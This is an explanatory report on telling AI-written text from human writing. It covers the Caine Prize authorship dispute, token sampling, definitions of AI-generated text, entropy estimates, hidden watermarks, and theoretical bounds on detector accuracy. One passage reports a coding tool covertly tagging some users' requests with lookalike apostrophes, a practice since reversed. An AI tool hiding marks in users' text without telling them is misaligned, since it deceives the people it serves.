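# Attributing text to its author when AI writing resembles human writing

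## What does it mean to attribute a text to its author?

Attribution means inferring from a text who or what produced it. For a long time, the possible sources were all people. Scholars compared vocabulary and sentence length to work out who had written an unsigned pamphlet or a play of disputed authorship, and the statistical study of writing style became known as stylometry. Now the source may also be a language model, a program that generates text piece by piece. Teachers, editors and prize juries routinely have to ask whether they are reading machine text, meaning text whose words a language model generated.

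Language models learn from human writing. If they came to write exactly as people do, it might no longer be possible to tell from a finished text whether a machine wrote it, or which person did. As of late 2026 this has not happened, and detectors, which judge from the text alone, still catch most machine text. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) found that the strongest general-purpose language models now detect machine text as well as purpose-built detectors do, and can often name the person who wrote a human text.

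Attribution covers several separate questions, and one short story raised nearly all of them in 2026. In October, the Zimbabwean writer Simbarashe Steyn Kundizeza won the Caine Prize for African Writing with "The Blue Fighter". According to *Zimbabwe's Caine Prize winner rejects claim he used AI* (Mutsaka, 2026), The Atlantic then reported that the detector Pangram had rated the whole story as AI-generated, except for an excerpt from another author's poem. Kundizeza denied using AI. He also rejected the suggestion that differences from his earlier work counted against him, saying that writers "don't produce work from a single fixed template".

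The prize's trustees opened a review. On 11 November they announced that it had found no evidence of generative AI and that the award stood, according to the Caine Prize's *Press* page. They will also require AI declarations from publishers and shortlisted writers from 2027. Other literary prizes had similar disputes during the year. All the accused authors were nonwhite, as NPR's *A Zimbabwean writer won a prestigious literary award* (2026) noted, so people have asked about bias as well as authorship.

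### The separate questions

The Atlantic's article raised the question of whether a machine wrote the story. Answering it puts the story in a class, human or machine, but does not name an author. If a machine wrote it, readers may also want to know which model did, and that can be much harder to determine. Desai and colleagues had language models guess which laboratory's model had produced stories, news articles and op-eds. Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon were both right for 98% of the texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, but for at most 35% of the texts from eight other laboratories. They usually mistook the output of Moonshot's Kimi K3 for Claude's. Even a correct identification does not establish who typed the prompt.

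Attributing a text to a human leaves open which human wrote it. If a student pays a classmate to write an essay, a detector that labels the essay human is correct, but the instructor does not learn from this whether the student wrote it, which is what the instructor needs to know.

A text can be attributed to a person in two ways. Author identification means finding out who wrote the text, with or without a list of candidates. Authorship verification means checking whether a particular person wrote it, usually by comparing it with that person's known writing. An identification method can always return the nearest match, even when it has no information about the real author, while verification can give the answer "no" without naming anyone else.

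Verification also needs enough samples of a writer's work. Dycke, Sakharova and colleagues (2026), in *'Your AI Text is not Mine'*, wanted to include a form of it in their tests on texts from 99 writers, but dropped it because most of the writers had contributed only one unaided text. Kundizeza's objection applies here too, because a change of genre or five years of practice can produce a mismatch even when there is no second author.

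Even if verification firmly identifies the writer, it leaves open whether the writer used only permitted help. Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, imagines a biology student whose essay a detector marks "98% AI-generated", a figure that could be a probability, a share of sentences or a rescaled score. To justify a penalty, the instructor has to infer first that a machine was the source, then that this student used it, then that the use broke a rule. Schnell argues that each step needs its own evidence. A student can use a tool, whether a forbidden one or an allowed grammar checker, and still be the author of the essay.

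Dycke and colleagues provide some evidence of how badly the last step can fail. They scored ten detectors on the same texts under several labelling rules. The two commercial products, GPTZero and Pangram, did best when the label meant that most of a document came from a model. They did worst of all ten when the label depended on what the writer had asked the model to do, with language polishing allowed and everything else banned.

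A detector can correctly identify AI writing in a text that breaks no rule. In August 2026, the *Wall Street Journal* published an op-ed by the investor Stanley Druckenmiller that Pangram rated as 100% AI-generated. Druckenmiller responded, "Of course I used AI" (Rajendhran, Choi and colleagues, 2026, *IdeaLens*). The newspaper found no breach of its policy. Its editorial page editor, Paul Gigot, said the test was whether a piece "reflects an author's original argument" (Nover, 2026, *Wall Street Journal defends billionaire's use of AI to write op-ed*). The newspaper's newsroom follows different standards, so editors there might have judged the same prose differently.

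### How a language model writes

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, which typically has many tens of thousands of tokens. The program then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process.

Suppose the text so far is "The harvest failed because of the". The model might give "drought" a probability of 0.35, "rain" 0.12 and "war" 0.08, with the remainder spread thinly over everything else (the figures are invented). Most draws will not produce "drought", though it is the likeliest single word. If the draw gives "rain", the next set of probabilities follows from a sentence about rain. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities at each step:

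P(text) = p(first token) × p(second token, given the first) × p(third token, given the first two) × …

A model with a given prompt assigns a probability to every possible text, and running it draws one text at random according to those probabilities. This is why the same prompt can give different answers.

Operators can adjust the draw with a setting called temperature, written T, which raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they sum to one. T = 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. T = 0.5 squares each probability, so "drought", which was about three times as likely as "rain", becomes more than eight times as likely. As T approaches zero, the program always takes the most likely token.

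Plain text does not record how its words were chosen. A program that picks a word by drawing from a set of probabilities outputs only the word, and "drought" is the same seven letters whether a program or a farmer wrote it. Any evidence of authorship in the wording has to come from the pattern of many word choices.

The probabilities depend on training, which has two stages. Developers first train a base model only to predict the next token in a huge collection of text written mostly by people. A base model continues whatever text it receives, whether that is the first lines of a recipe or of an angry letter. This training pushes the model towards the varied habits of human writing.

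Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant. Developers train it on examples of good answers, then have people or other programs rate its answers and adjust the model so that highly rated ones become more probable. The model still draws tokens in the same way, but the probabilities have shifted away from plain imitation of human text. Nearly everyone who uses a chatbot is using a post-trained model. This matters for detection because, as Geng and Poibeau (2025) point out in *On the Detectability of LLM-Generated Text*, detectors mostly learn from such models' replies to common, direct prompts. Those replies are a small part of what models can write.

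### Where evidence of origin comes from

Style is always available as evidence because it is in the text itself, and nobody has to cooperate to provide it. It can only show that an author is more or less likely, since people and machines can write like each other. Pangram's result for "The Blue Fighter" and the comparison with Kundizeza's earlier work both relied on style.

A watermark is a statistical pattern that a model's operator puts into the random draw of words, and that anyone with the right secret key can test for. It remains in the text when somebody copies it. But it exists only if the operator chose to put it in, and because it marks a model's output, it cannot confirm that a human wrote a text.

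A provenance record is information about how a text was produced, kept beside the text, such as saved drafts, an editing history or a log of exchanges with a chatbot. Some records also carry a digital signature. A record can describe things that the text itself does not contain. It can also be incomplete, and Schnell warns that a valid signature does not make the recorded history true.

The Caine Prize review used this last sort of evidence. An independent forensic investigator analysed the metadata of four Word files, which represented up to 27 hours of writing and editing, and the reviewers interviewed the author, the judges and the magazine that had first published the story. The style and the records supported opposite conclusions, and the trustees relied on the records. They also stated that detection tools alone are not a reliable basis for determining authorship.

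### What "written by AI" can mean

So far this report has treated every text as either "machine" or "human". Schnell lists writing processes for which neither label is obviously right. One writer drafts an essay alone and has a model correct the grammar. Another writes every sentence but follows a model's outline. A third supplies the argument, has a model draft the essay, and then rebuilds each paragraph while correcting the reasoning. A fourth develops the essay through a long dialogue with a model, accepting some suggestions and rejecting others.

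Schnell also lists definitions of "AI-generated" that someone might have in mind. Four of them, applied to these four writers, give the following answers.

| How the writer worked | Do any machine words remain? | Are most words the machine's? | Did a machine write the first draft? | Did the argument or structure come from a machine? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine corrects grammar | Yes, a few | No | No | No |
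| Machine outline, human sentences | No | No | No | Yes |
| Human argument, machine draft, human rewriting | Probably | Depends on the rewriting | Yes | No |
| Long exchange | Probably | Depends | Hard to say | Partly |

No two of the columns agree. Anyone building a detector has to label its training texts using one column or some mixture of them, and the detector's reported accuracy is measured against that choice.

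Published definitions of AI-generated text vary widely. One that Geng and Poibeau collected covers any text "produced, modified, or extended by a machine", so correcting a single comma might be enough. Another requires the output to be "cohesive, grammatically sound, and pertinent", which would exclude incoherent model output. The benchmarks that Desai and colleagues used label a human text as machine-written once a model has processed it, and in the lightest case the model had changed a median of 2% of the words. Pangram labels a text as AI-assisted only when the editing passes a threshold. Desai and colleagues therefore left Pangram out of that part of their comparison, because it would have scored lower just for using a different definition.

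Dycke and colleagues try to clear this up by separating a text's history from its label. The history covers whether a person, a model or some mixture of the two produced each token, and which prompt was used. A rule then assigns the label, and they describe seven such rules. The simplest labels a text AI if the share of tokens that came from the model reaches a threshold. A text with 30% machine tokens is therefore AI at a threshold of 10% and human at a threshold of 50%. Another rule uses a reference collection of human text instead of the history and counts matching wording as human, so a stock phrase counts as human even when a model produced it.

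They also recorded how people choose to write with a model. Participants worked in an editor that logged every insertion, deletion and prompt, and 362 texts passed the quality checks, 95 of them written without help. On average the model supplied about half the tokens, and the text switched between human and machine wording some 23 times. These texts averaged 459 words, so a switch came roughly every twenty words. Novels or legal briefs may differ from short essays written in a study session, but the finding suggests that dividing a co-written text into human and machine passages may be unrealistic too.

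Schnell's own article is an example of the long exchange. He asked GPT-5.6 Pro whether anyone could ever identify an AI-written essay with certainty. Readers know from his account that the model proposed structures, literature and parts of early drafts, and that he chose the direction, corrected errors and rewrote most sections.

### Ideas and prose

Gigot defended the Druckenmiller column by distinguishing who had the ideas from who wrote the sentences, a distinction that many policies on AI use now make. Rajendhran and colleagues define a document's ideas as its author's choices of claims, events and organisation, and its prose as the words used to express them. Older research on the psychology of writing similarly separates planning a text from turning the plan into sentences. The ideas and the prose can each come from a person or a model, which gives four combinations. Attribution is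 difficult in the two where one supplies the ideas and the other writes the prose.

To test whether a text's plan and its prose can be attributed separately, they had 17 computer science students and faculty write 50 stories from outlines. Each outline came from a story by GPT-5.6 Sol, which the writers never saw. Pangram flagged 8% of the results as AI, about what one would expect from a detector that responds to prose. IdeaLens, a detector that Rajendhran and colleagues had trained on paraphrased outlines of documents so that it could not rely on the documents' wording, flagged 68%. In a reverse experiment, models did all the writing and people contributed more of the plan at each step. IdeaLens flagged 95% of the documents when the prompt gave only a topic and 7% when it gave a full human outline. Pangram still flagged 92% of the documents written from a full human outline.

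Fifty stories is a small sample, and IdeaLens missed nearly a third of them. Its training labels also came from Pangram, on the assumption that the words and ideas of an ordinary web page share a source. Still, the two detectors gave opposite answers about the same documents, each in line with what it was built to detect. That is decent evidence that who came up with a text's ideas and who wrote its prose are separate questions. They are probably easier to separate in an op-ed than in a poem, where the wording is a large part of what the poet decided to say.

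IdeaLens also rated the ideas in Druckenmiller's column as AI-generated. Rajendhran and colleagues call this a prediction, not direct evidence of how the column came about. Gigot produced no chat logs or drafts to support his view.

Even a perfect detector of both ideas and prose would not help in some cases. *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (Las Vergnas, 2026) describes two hypothetical researchers. One has a model construct an argument and accepts it without examining it. The other develops and tests the same argument in a long dialogue with the model. Both then ask the model to write up the argument and receive identical text. In practice, the careful researcher's text would often differ somewhere, perhaps in an objection that the other never thought of. But when the texts are identical, dividing them more finely or adding categories does not help tell the researchers apart, and an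 assessor would have to see the conversations.

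## Why would it matter that text is made of few symbols?

The investigator in the Caine Prize review could examine Word files and their metadata. Most readers have only the words, which give them much less to go on than a photograph or a recording would. Some writers conclude that attribution from text alone will eventually fail. Put together, the reasoning has four steps:

1. Plain text is a sequence of symbols from a small set of letters, digits and punctuation marks, and anyone can copy it perfectly.
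2. Nothing lies beneath the symbols. A photograph contains faint noise from the camera, but a sentence has no such layer, so all the evidence of its origin is in the choice and order of its words.
3. Developers train language models to predict those choices.
4. As the models improve, the differences between machine text and human text shrink, and a test that uses only the text loses its grip.

Parts of this argument predate language models. In Borges's short story *The Library of Babel*, a librarian notices that every book in a vast library uses the same twenty-five symbols (twenty-two letters, the space, the comma and the full stop) and that no two books are identical. The librarian concludes that the shelves hold every possible combination of those symbols.

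In *There is no such thing as human-generated text* (2023), Drozd applied a similar idea to AI. He imagined a list of every text of up to 100 words that uses only the 1,000 most common English words. A person might arrive at one of those texts by thinking, a language model by statistics, and somebody with unlimited time by searching the list, but the text would be the same. Drozd therefore called its human origin "a matter of historical contingency" and concluded that how anyone arrived at it is "in general impossible to discern".

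The claim that better models are harder to detect goes back at least to *Limits of Detecting Text Generated by Large-Scale Language Models* (Varshney, Keskar and Socher, 2020), which treats detection as a statistical test. The clearest statement of the contrast with images is Goedecke's *Text AI watermarks will always be trivial to remove* (2026), which describes text as "a very compressed medium".

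### Counting the possible texts

Drozd's list is finite but very long. With 1,000 words to choose from at each of 100 positions, there are 1,000^100, or 10^300, sequences, far more than the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe. (Drozd's post has the two numbers reversed, as 100^1,000.)

The list of possible texts is finite, but that proves little about where a text came from. A 12-megapixel camera can also produce only a finite number of different files, although that number has about 87 million digits. Forensic examiners can still often match a photograph to a camera, because small flaws in the sensor leave a faint, fixed pattern in its pictures. A small set of symbols does not prove much either, since every digital file consists of just two, 0 and 1.

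Drozd is right that a person could, in principle, have written anything a model writes. Goedecke made the same point in an earlier post, *AI detection tools cannot prove that text is AI-generated*. Wording alone therefore can't establish who wrote a text with certainty, but attribution rarely needs certainty. If someone showed you a record of a hundred coin tosses, all heads, you would reasonably conclude that the coin had two heads, because a fair coin could produce that record but has only about a one in 10^30 chance of doing so. Similarly, a text is evidence about its source when one possible source is much more likely than another to produce it.

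Drozd's argument also assumes that each situation has one right text, which people and machines reach by different routes. That is true of a phone number or the answer to a sum. But fifty witnesses to the same car accident will give fifty descriptions, most of them adequate, and each will depend partly on who the witness is. Evidence of authorship comes from this freedom to choose among adequate texts, so it helps to know how much of it there is.

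### How much choice a page contains

Claude Shannon, the mathematician who founded information theory, estimated how predictable English is with a guessing game in *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951). A volunteer guessed an unfamiliar passage one letter at a time, seeing all the text so far and guessing again after each mistake. In one run, the volunteer got 79 of 102 symbols on the first attempt and needed more than five attempts for only eight. Mistakes were most common at the beginnings of words and syllables, where the text could still continue in several ways. The rest of a word was usually easy to guess from its start.

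Shannon used such results to estimate entropy, the amount of free choice in a text, which he measured in bits. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If English used the 26 letters and the space equally often and in random order, each symbol would carry 4.76 bits. When volunteers knew the preceding 100 letters, the figure was between 0.6 and 1.3 bits, and Shannon's rough estimate was one bit per letter. Spelling, grammar and sense account for the difference between 4.76 bits and one.

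Language models can now play the same game with much longer passages. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (Scheibner, Smith and Bialek, 2025) measured how many bits each of four models needed to encode what came next in text from the web, using a larger alphabet of 93 characters that included capitals, digits and punctuation. With 100 characters of context, the results were within Shannon's bounds, and they kept falling slowly as the context grew to about 10,000 characters. One bit per character is therefore a reasonable rough estimate for a page, but it is probably too high for the later pages of a long document.

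A 300-word passage has about 1,800 characters, including spaces and punctuation. At one bit per character, it contains about 1,800 bits of free choice, or roughly 1,100 to 2,300 using Shannon's bounds.

Singling out one person among eight billion takes about 33 bits, because 33 yes-or-no answers can distinguish 2^33, or 8.6 billion, cases. That is less than 2% of the information in the passage. Telling a human from a machine takes only one bit. So if attribution fails, the reason cannot be that the passage holds too few bits.

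But most of the 1,800 bits depend on what the writer wants to say, and only a small part on who the writer is. If that part were 1%, a figure chosen only for illustration, the passage would give 18 bits of evidence about its author, enough to cut eight billion candidates to about 30,000. Narrowing them to one would take 33 bits, or about 550 words.

Real evidence adds up less neatly than the calculation assumes. A writer's fondness for semicolons is informative the first few times it appears, but later uses add little. The calculation also assumes that the investigator has samples from everybody on Earth. It shows that a page has room for traces of its author, but experiments are needed to find out whether authors leave enough of them and whether anyone can detect them.

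The amount of choice also varies greatly from text to text. Answering "Paris" to a question about the capital of France involves almost no choice, so nobody could tell who wrote it. The same is true of much of a standard contract. Scheibner and colleagues found that as the context grew, their models became almost certain about a rising share of the next tokens. Poems took noticeably more bits per character than web pages or Wikipedia articles. This may be because poems involve more choice, in which case a poem would give an investigator more evidence than an encyclopedia entry of the same length. The models may also have seen less poetry in training, and Scheibner and colleagues could not separate the two explanations.

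### What lies beneath a photograph

An uncompressed 12-megapixel photograph has 12 million pixels, each with three 8-bit colour values, for a total of 288 million bits. That is 160,000 times the figure for the 300-word passage. This somewhat overstates the difference, because it compares a raw file with text at its theoretical minimum. Stored at the usual 8 bits per character, the passage takes 14,400 bits, and the photograph is still 20,000 times larger.

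How much of the file can change without anyone noticing matters more here than its size. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, illustrates this with two green squares that look identical although their colour codes differ by one bit. Changing the last bit of every colour value in the 12-megapixel photograph would alter up to 36 million bits, and most people would see the same picture. These last bits contain camera noise, and they can also hold a watermark.

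Text has no room for such changes. In the usual encoding of English text, the letters "c" and "b" also differ by a single bit, and flipping it turns "cat" into "bat".

Sound recordings, like photographs, can be changed slightly without people noticing. Anderson and Petitcolas (1998), in *On The Limits of Steganography*, a survey of ways to hide messages inside other material, randomly deleted some of the samples in a digital recording and duplicated about as many others. They could do this to one sample in 500 in classical music before they or their laboratory colleagues heard a difference, and to one in 50 in speech with more sophisticated processing. Deleting one character in 50 from a 300-word passage would leave 36 errors, and a reader would notice by the second line.

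Shannon estimated that English is highly redundant, with nearly four fifths of what the alphabet could carry going to spelling, grammar and sense, so Goedecke's phrase "very compressed" needs some care. But readers know those rules, and a change that breaks them looks like a mistake. Text lacks the kind of redundancy that images have, which people cannot see.

Invisible redundancy is also easy to lose. EFF points out that rotating or resizing an image can destroy a mark in its least perceptible bits, and that someone who wants to remove the mark can set those bits to zero. Anderson and Petitcolas argue more generally that the bits a person can safely alter make no noticeable difference, so an efficient compression program might discard them.

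Perfect copying helps the investigator because every accurate copy of a text keeps all the evidence in its wording, whereas repeated saving and resizing can remove the traces in a photograph. To find out whether James Madison or Alexander Hamilton had written twelve disputed essays in *The Federalist Papers*, researchers compared the two men's habitual word choices. The essays date from the 1780s, and those habits were still present after many reprintings.

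### Marks below the level of words

Punctuation and spelling can be evidence of who wrote a text, as well as the choice and order of words. A writer may put a comma before "and" in a list, use semicolons where others use full stops, or type two spaces after a sentence. They may also use British or American spelling, or misspell a word the same way each time. These habits are part of the symbol sequence, so a careful copy preserves them.

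Habits of spelling and punctuation are fragile because many people and programs change them for reasons unrelated to authorship. Phones correct spelling, and magazines put every contributor's commas into house style. A chatbot asked only to fix a student's grammar may remove most of these habits from the text. They are also easy to imitate, since one line of a prompt can ask for British spelling and no semicolons. Vocabulary and the order of the argument are better evidence because editors who change the commas usually leave both alone.

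The characters themselves can also hold information that readers do not see. Unicode, the standard computers use to represent characters, includes several kinds of space, and some letters and apostrophes that look almost exactly like others. A program that chose between two similar spaces at each of the 299 gaps in a 300-word passage could store 299 bits, about nine times as many as it would need to identify any person on Earth.

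The idea of marking text to identify its source is older than chatbots. Anderson and Petitcolas report a story that Margaret Thatcher, irritated by leaks of cabinet documents in the 1980s, had the government's word processors programmed to encode each machine's identity in the spacing between words so she could trace disloyal ministers.

Goedecke reports that Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code recently used lookalike apostrophes in the phrase "Today's date" to tag suspicious requests from users in China. Anthropic has since reversed this. Goedecke also pasted text from ChatGPT into a code editor, which flagged some of the spaces as unusual characters. He suspects this could be a watermark but is not sure.

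Unusual spaces are weak evidence by themselves because plenty of human text contains them. A regular pattern, such as a special space in every third gap, would be much stronger evidence. But a find-and-replace command or retyping the passage removes the pattern, and someone could just as easily insert it to make human text look machine-made.

### Do better predictions mean the same prose?

The argument so far applies to text in general. The step about training applies to language models and most needs evidence. Scheibner and colleagues note that success at Shannon's guessing game is "essentially the objective function" for training large language models, meaning the score that training is meant to improve.

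The mathematics shows what a perfect score would mean. Call the probabilities of human text P and the model's probabilities Q. The average number of bits that the model needs to encode human text, known as its cross-entropy, splits into two parts:

cross-entropy = H(P) + D(P‖Q)

H(P) is the entropy of human text, which training cannot reduce. D(P‖Q) is the extra loss from using the wrong probabilities, and it is zero only when the model's probabilities match the human ones.

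Suppose people continue a sentence with "drought" half the time and "rain" the other half. A model with those same probabilities needs one bit to encode each choice, while a model that gives "drought" 0.7 and "rain" 0.3 needs 1.126 bits on average. Further training can remove the extra 0.126 bits. Until it does, a detector that compares the two sets of probabilities can gather the same 0.126 bits of evidence per choice, on average, from a human text.

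Varshney and colleagues used this relation to show that output from models with lower cross-entropy is harder to distinguish from authentic text. If the gap between the two closed completely, no test on the text alone could do better than guessing, but as long as any gap remains, longer texts are easier to detect. The paper dates from when GPT-2 was a leading model, but the relation does not depend on the model.

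This does not show that training will close the gap, because the score is an average, and a model can improve it while still getting some things wrong. Three of the four models that Scheibner and colleagues tested agreed almost perfectly when they had more than 1,000 characters of context, but the models differed widely when they had fewer than 100. Scheibner and colleagues infer that a model can predict long texts well while missing some of the short-range structure that comes from spelling and grammar. The models were small, with one to eight billion parameters, so the largest ones may do better. Still, if models can score alike and differ in detail, a good score does not guarantee that a model matches human writing in detail.

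One such difference is in how often each letter occurs. *Beyond Perplexity* (2026) compares letter frequencies in human and machine text, using 642,274 samples from four models across five subject areas. Its explanation is that models, trained on huge mixed collections, come close to the letter frequencies of English overall, while people's vary with their subject. Adding a score based on letter frequencies to three existing detectors improved all three, especially in specialised fields. These detectors rely on perplexity, a measure of how well a language model predicts a text, and the letter score had almost no correlation with it. So some of the evidence can be in the few symbols themselves, even though their frequencies are among the simplest patterns a model could learn. The study covers only four models, so it can't establish how long this difference will last.

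Post-training also pulls a chatbot's prose away from plain imitation of human writing. In his earlier post, Goedecke accepts that this gives the leading chatbots a similar "house style" that a program can learn to recognise. He argues that detectors cannot prove anything, but by that argument they could still be right most of the time. Better prediction alone would not remove a style that comes from post-training, so detectors can keep working while base models get closer to human text.

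Even if machine text had exactly the same mixture of styles as human text, people would still write differently from one another, as Madison did from Hamilton, and a page would still have room for 33 bits about its author. To keep individuals from being identified, a model would have to reproduce one particular person's choices so closely that an investigator could not tell the imitation from the original. A model with a good average score on everybody's writing may not be able to do that.

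## What can any detector do if the two kinds of prose become alike?

Nobody knows whether language models will ever choose words exactly as people do, but for any given degree of resemblance between human and AI prose, we can calculate how often the best possible detector would be wrong. This limit applies to every detector that judges from the text alone, including ones nobody has built yet. It is easiest to derive when the investigator has no other writing by the author and only wants to know whether a person or a machine wrote the text.

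### Two lotteries

Schnell describes the problem as a pair of lotteries over all possible texts. The human lottery draws each text with the probability that a person would write it, and the machine lottery draws each text with the probability that a model would. Somebody tosses a fair coin to choose a lottery, draws one text and passes it to the detector, which has to name the lottery. To make the detector as good as possible, suppose that it has the exact probability of every text under both lotteries, which no real detector has.

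Its best strategy is to name whichever lottery was more likely to produce the text. It will then be wrong whenever the less likely lottery produced it. As an example, take texts of only one word, the word that completes "The harvest failed because of the" (the figures are invented):

| Word | Human lottery | Machine lottery | Smaller of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| drought | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
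| rain | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| war | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| locusts | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The last column adds up to 0.80, which is the overlap between the lotteries. The total variation distance, or TV, is what remains: 0.20. It runs from 0, when the lotteries are identical, to 1, when no text can come from both. Since the coin chose each lottery half the time, the detector's average error is half the overlap:

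best average error = ½ × (1 − TV)

In the example, the lowest possible error rate is 40%. The best detector labels a text as machine-written if it contains "drought" and as human-written otherwise. It wrongly flags the 40% of people who wrote "drought" and misses the 40% of machine texts that use another word. Guessing would be wrong 50% of the time, so even the best detector is only slightly better than guessing.

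The formula assumes that half of all texts come from machines. When machine text is rare, most accusations can be wrong even if the detector is good. In Schnell's example, 1% of 10,000 essays are machine text, and a detector catches 95% of the machine text and wrongly flags 5% of the human text. It flags 95 machine essays and 495 human ones.

### What the limit does to a working detector

An instructor probably cares more about false accusations than about the average error. By the same reasoning, the share of machine texts a detector catches can exceed the share of human texts it wrongly flags by at most the total variation distance (TV) between the two kinds of prose.

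Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023) applied this result to AI text in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* They suggested that a plagiarism checker should wrongly flag fewer than 1% of human texts and catch more than 90% of machine texts. No detector can do this if TV is 0.89 or less, meaning that the distributions of human and machine text overlap by at least 11%.

They also used the limit to bound AUROC, a common measure of detectors. Most detectors give each text a score, and the user sets the threshold above which a text counts as machine-written. Lowering the threshold catches more machine text but also flags more human text. AUROC is the area under the curve that plots the share of machine text caught against the false positive rate at every threshold. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen machine text scores higher than a randomly chosen human one, counting ties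 as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

The curve can never rise above the false positive rate plus TV, or above 1. This leaves an unreachable triangle in the corner of the plot, with two sides of length 1 − TV. Subtracting its area from 1 gives the bound:

AUROC ≤ 1 − (1 − TV)²/2 = 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

| TV | Best average error | Highest possible AUROC | Most machine text caught at a 1% false positive rate |
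|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 45% | 0.595 | 11% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 0.875 | 51% |
| 0.9 | 5% | 0.995 | 91% |

When TV is 0.5, the upper bound on AUROC is 0.875, but any detector that wrongly flags at most one person in a hundred still misses at least 49% of machine text. Even the best detector may not reach the bound. In the harvest example, the bound is 0.68 and the best detector's AUROC is 0.615.

Sadasivan and colleagues prove that the bound holds for all efficient detectors, with a negligible correction, even when a computer calculates the model's "random" draws from a starting number called a seed, as is usual. For a given prompt, such a model can produce at most one text per seed. A person would almost never write one of those texts, so the strict TV between human and machine text is close to 1. Sadasivan and colleagues argue that without the seed, no detector could use this difference in a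 feasible amount of computing time. The limit does not apply to a watermark, because its secret key gives the detector the kind of information a seed would.

### Early evidence that the distance shrinks

The bound is a concern only if the total variation distance (TV) between AI and human text shrinks as models improve. Sadasivan and colleagues assumed that it does and ran two experiments to support the assumption.

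For one of them, they invented a miniature language in which every text had three tokens and a table of random probabilities determined which token followed which. They trained small neural networks of several sizes on 20,000 of these texts. Because the language was so small, they could calculate TV exactly, and it fell as the networks grew.

Real text has too many possible sequences for the researchers to measure the distance between human and AI text directly, so they sorted its tokens into five groups of roughly equal size and replaced each token with its group. They then compared the sequences of groups in WebText, a collection of web pages, with those in the output of four sizes of GPT-2, which OpenAI had trained on such pages. The distance was smaller for larger models at every sequence length they tried.

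However, grouping hides differences. If a model overuses "drought" and underuses "rain", and both words are in the same group, the two differences can cancel out. The distance between the grouped texts can't be larger than the true distance, and it could shrink while the true distance stayed the same. Sadasivan and colleagues acknowledge that the true distance is extremely difficult to estimate from a finite sample.

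GPT-2 also dates from 2019. It is a base model, and the experiment compared its output with the kind of text it had learned to imitate. The result is decent evidence that larger base models of that period imitated human text better. It could not show whether the trend would continue, or how post-training would change the distance between their output and human text.

### More text can make up for a small gap

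Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023; ICML 2024) replied in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* that a small total variation distance (TV) need not make detection hopeless. The distance between human and AI writing might be 0.1 for a single sentence, but it is larger for ten sentences from the same source and larger still for a thousand. They give the example of a Twitter account, where one post may reveal little about whether a bot runs it, but an investigator can collect hundreds.

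Suppose that each token has some feature with probability 50% in human text and 55% in machine text, independently of the other tokens. For one token, TV is 0.05, and the best detector is wrong 47.5% of the time.

A human text of 2,200 tokens will contain the feature about 1,100 times and a machine text of that length about 1,210 times, and each count typically varies by about 23. A detector can set its threshold at 1,155, which is 55 from both averages, more than twice the typical variation. It will then misclassify about 1% of each kind of text. The TV for the whole text is therefore about 0.98, even though it is 0.05 for each token.

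If the machine's rate is 51% instead, the same accuracy takes about 54,000 tokens. At roughly three quarters of a word per token, 2,200 tokens is a long essay and 54,000 is a short novel. A gap a fifth of the size requires about 25 times as much text because the difference between the two averages grows in proportion to the length of the text, while the random variation grows only with the square root of the length.

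Chakraborty and colleagues proved more generally that if the total variation distance (TV) between the two kinds of prose is δ for one sample, the number of independent samples needed to reach a given AUROC grows as 1/δ². A sample is a sentence or a whole text, not a token.

Some differences can be detected with much less text. Suppose that 1% of machine tokens are a symbol that people never type. The TV per token is 0.01, the same as for 50% against 51%, but about 460 tokens are enough, since 99% of machine texts of that length contain the symbol and no human text does. Real detectors can also combine many features. With ten independent features, each at 50% against 55%, the number of tokens needed would fall from 2,200 to 220.

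Chakraborty and colleagues tested the idea on models up to Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023. Giving a simple classifier two samples from the same source instead of one raised its AUROC from 0.73 to 0.97. Running the machine text through a paraphrasing program lowered detection by about 15%, but longer texts were still easier to detect. They also estimated that the best possible detector's AUROC rose from 0.58 with single words to 0.97 with six-word sequences. Part of that rise may be an artefact, because most six-word sequences occur only once in a collection of hundreds of short passages, so even two samples from the same source would look very different.

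### Where the reply weakens

Words in a document depend on one another. If the feature comes in runs of ten tokens, as digits might in a list of dates, then 2,200 tokens contain only 220 independent pieces of evidence, and the investigator needs 22,000 tokens. Sadasivan and colleagues raised this objection. Chakraborty and colleagues have a second theorem for dependent sentences, which divides a document into independent topics and adds a term for how strongly the sentences within a topic depend on one another.

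They conclude that detection is possible for any gap above zero, but the theorem does not fully support this, because the added term grows with the document. If every topic has ten sentences and the dependence has a strength of 0.1 on their scale, the guarantee holds only when the gap per sentence is above 0.18. Below that, detection might still work, but the theorem does not guarantee it, however long the text is.

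Schnell points out that extra text can never make the best detector worse, but it need not bring its error rate to zero. If a model's letters differed from human letters only in the opening line, a second page would not help.

Many texts are also short. In the example of 50% against 55%, the detector is wrong 16% of the time on a 300-word answer (about 400 tokens) and about one time in three on a 50-word comment. Sadasivan and colleagues point out that it may not be practical to ask a student for several essays on one assignment. An instructor can question the student instead, but that means gathering new evidence.

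Finally, a text may have more than one source. Wu, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Machine-Generated Text Detection from an Easy to Hard Supervision Perspective*, considered machine text in which a share α resembles human writing. In their bound, the gap shrinks from δ to (1 − α)δ, so detection needs a text 1/(1 − α)² times as long. If half of the text is human-like, the required length quadruples, from 2,200 tokens to almost 9,000. About half the tokens in the co-written texts that Dycke and colleagues collected were machine-written, and those texts averaged only 459 words.

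More text always helps eventually in that calculation, but Li, Chakraborty and Tewari (2026) show in *Robust Detection of LLM-Generated Text under Contamination* that it sometimes doesn't. They assume that each token depends on a fixed number of earlier ones, that there are many different human writers, and that something other than the model chooses a certain share of the tokens. If that share is large enough and the replacements are the right ones, the result exactly matches the writing of one of the humans.

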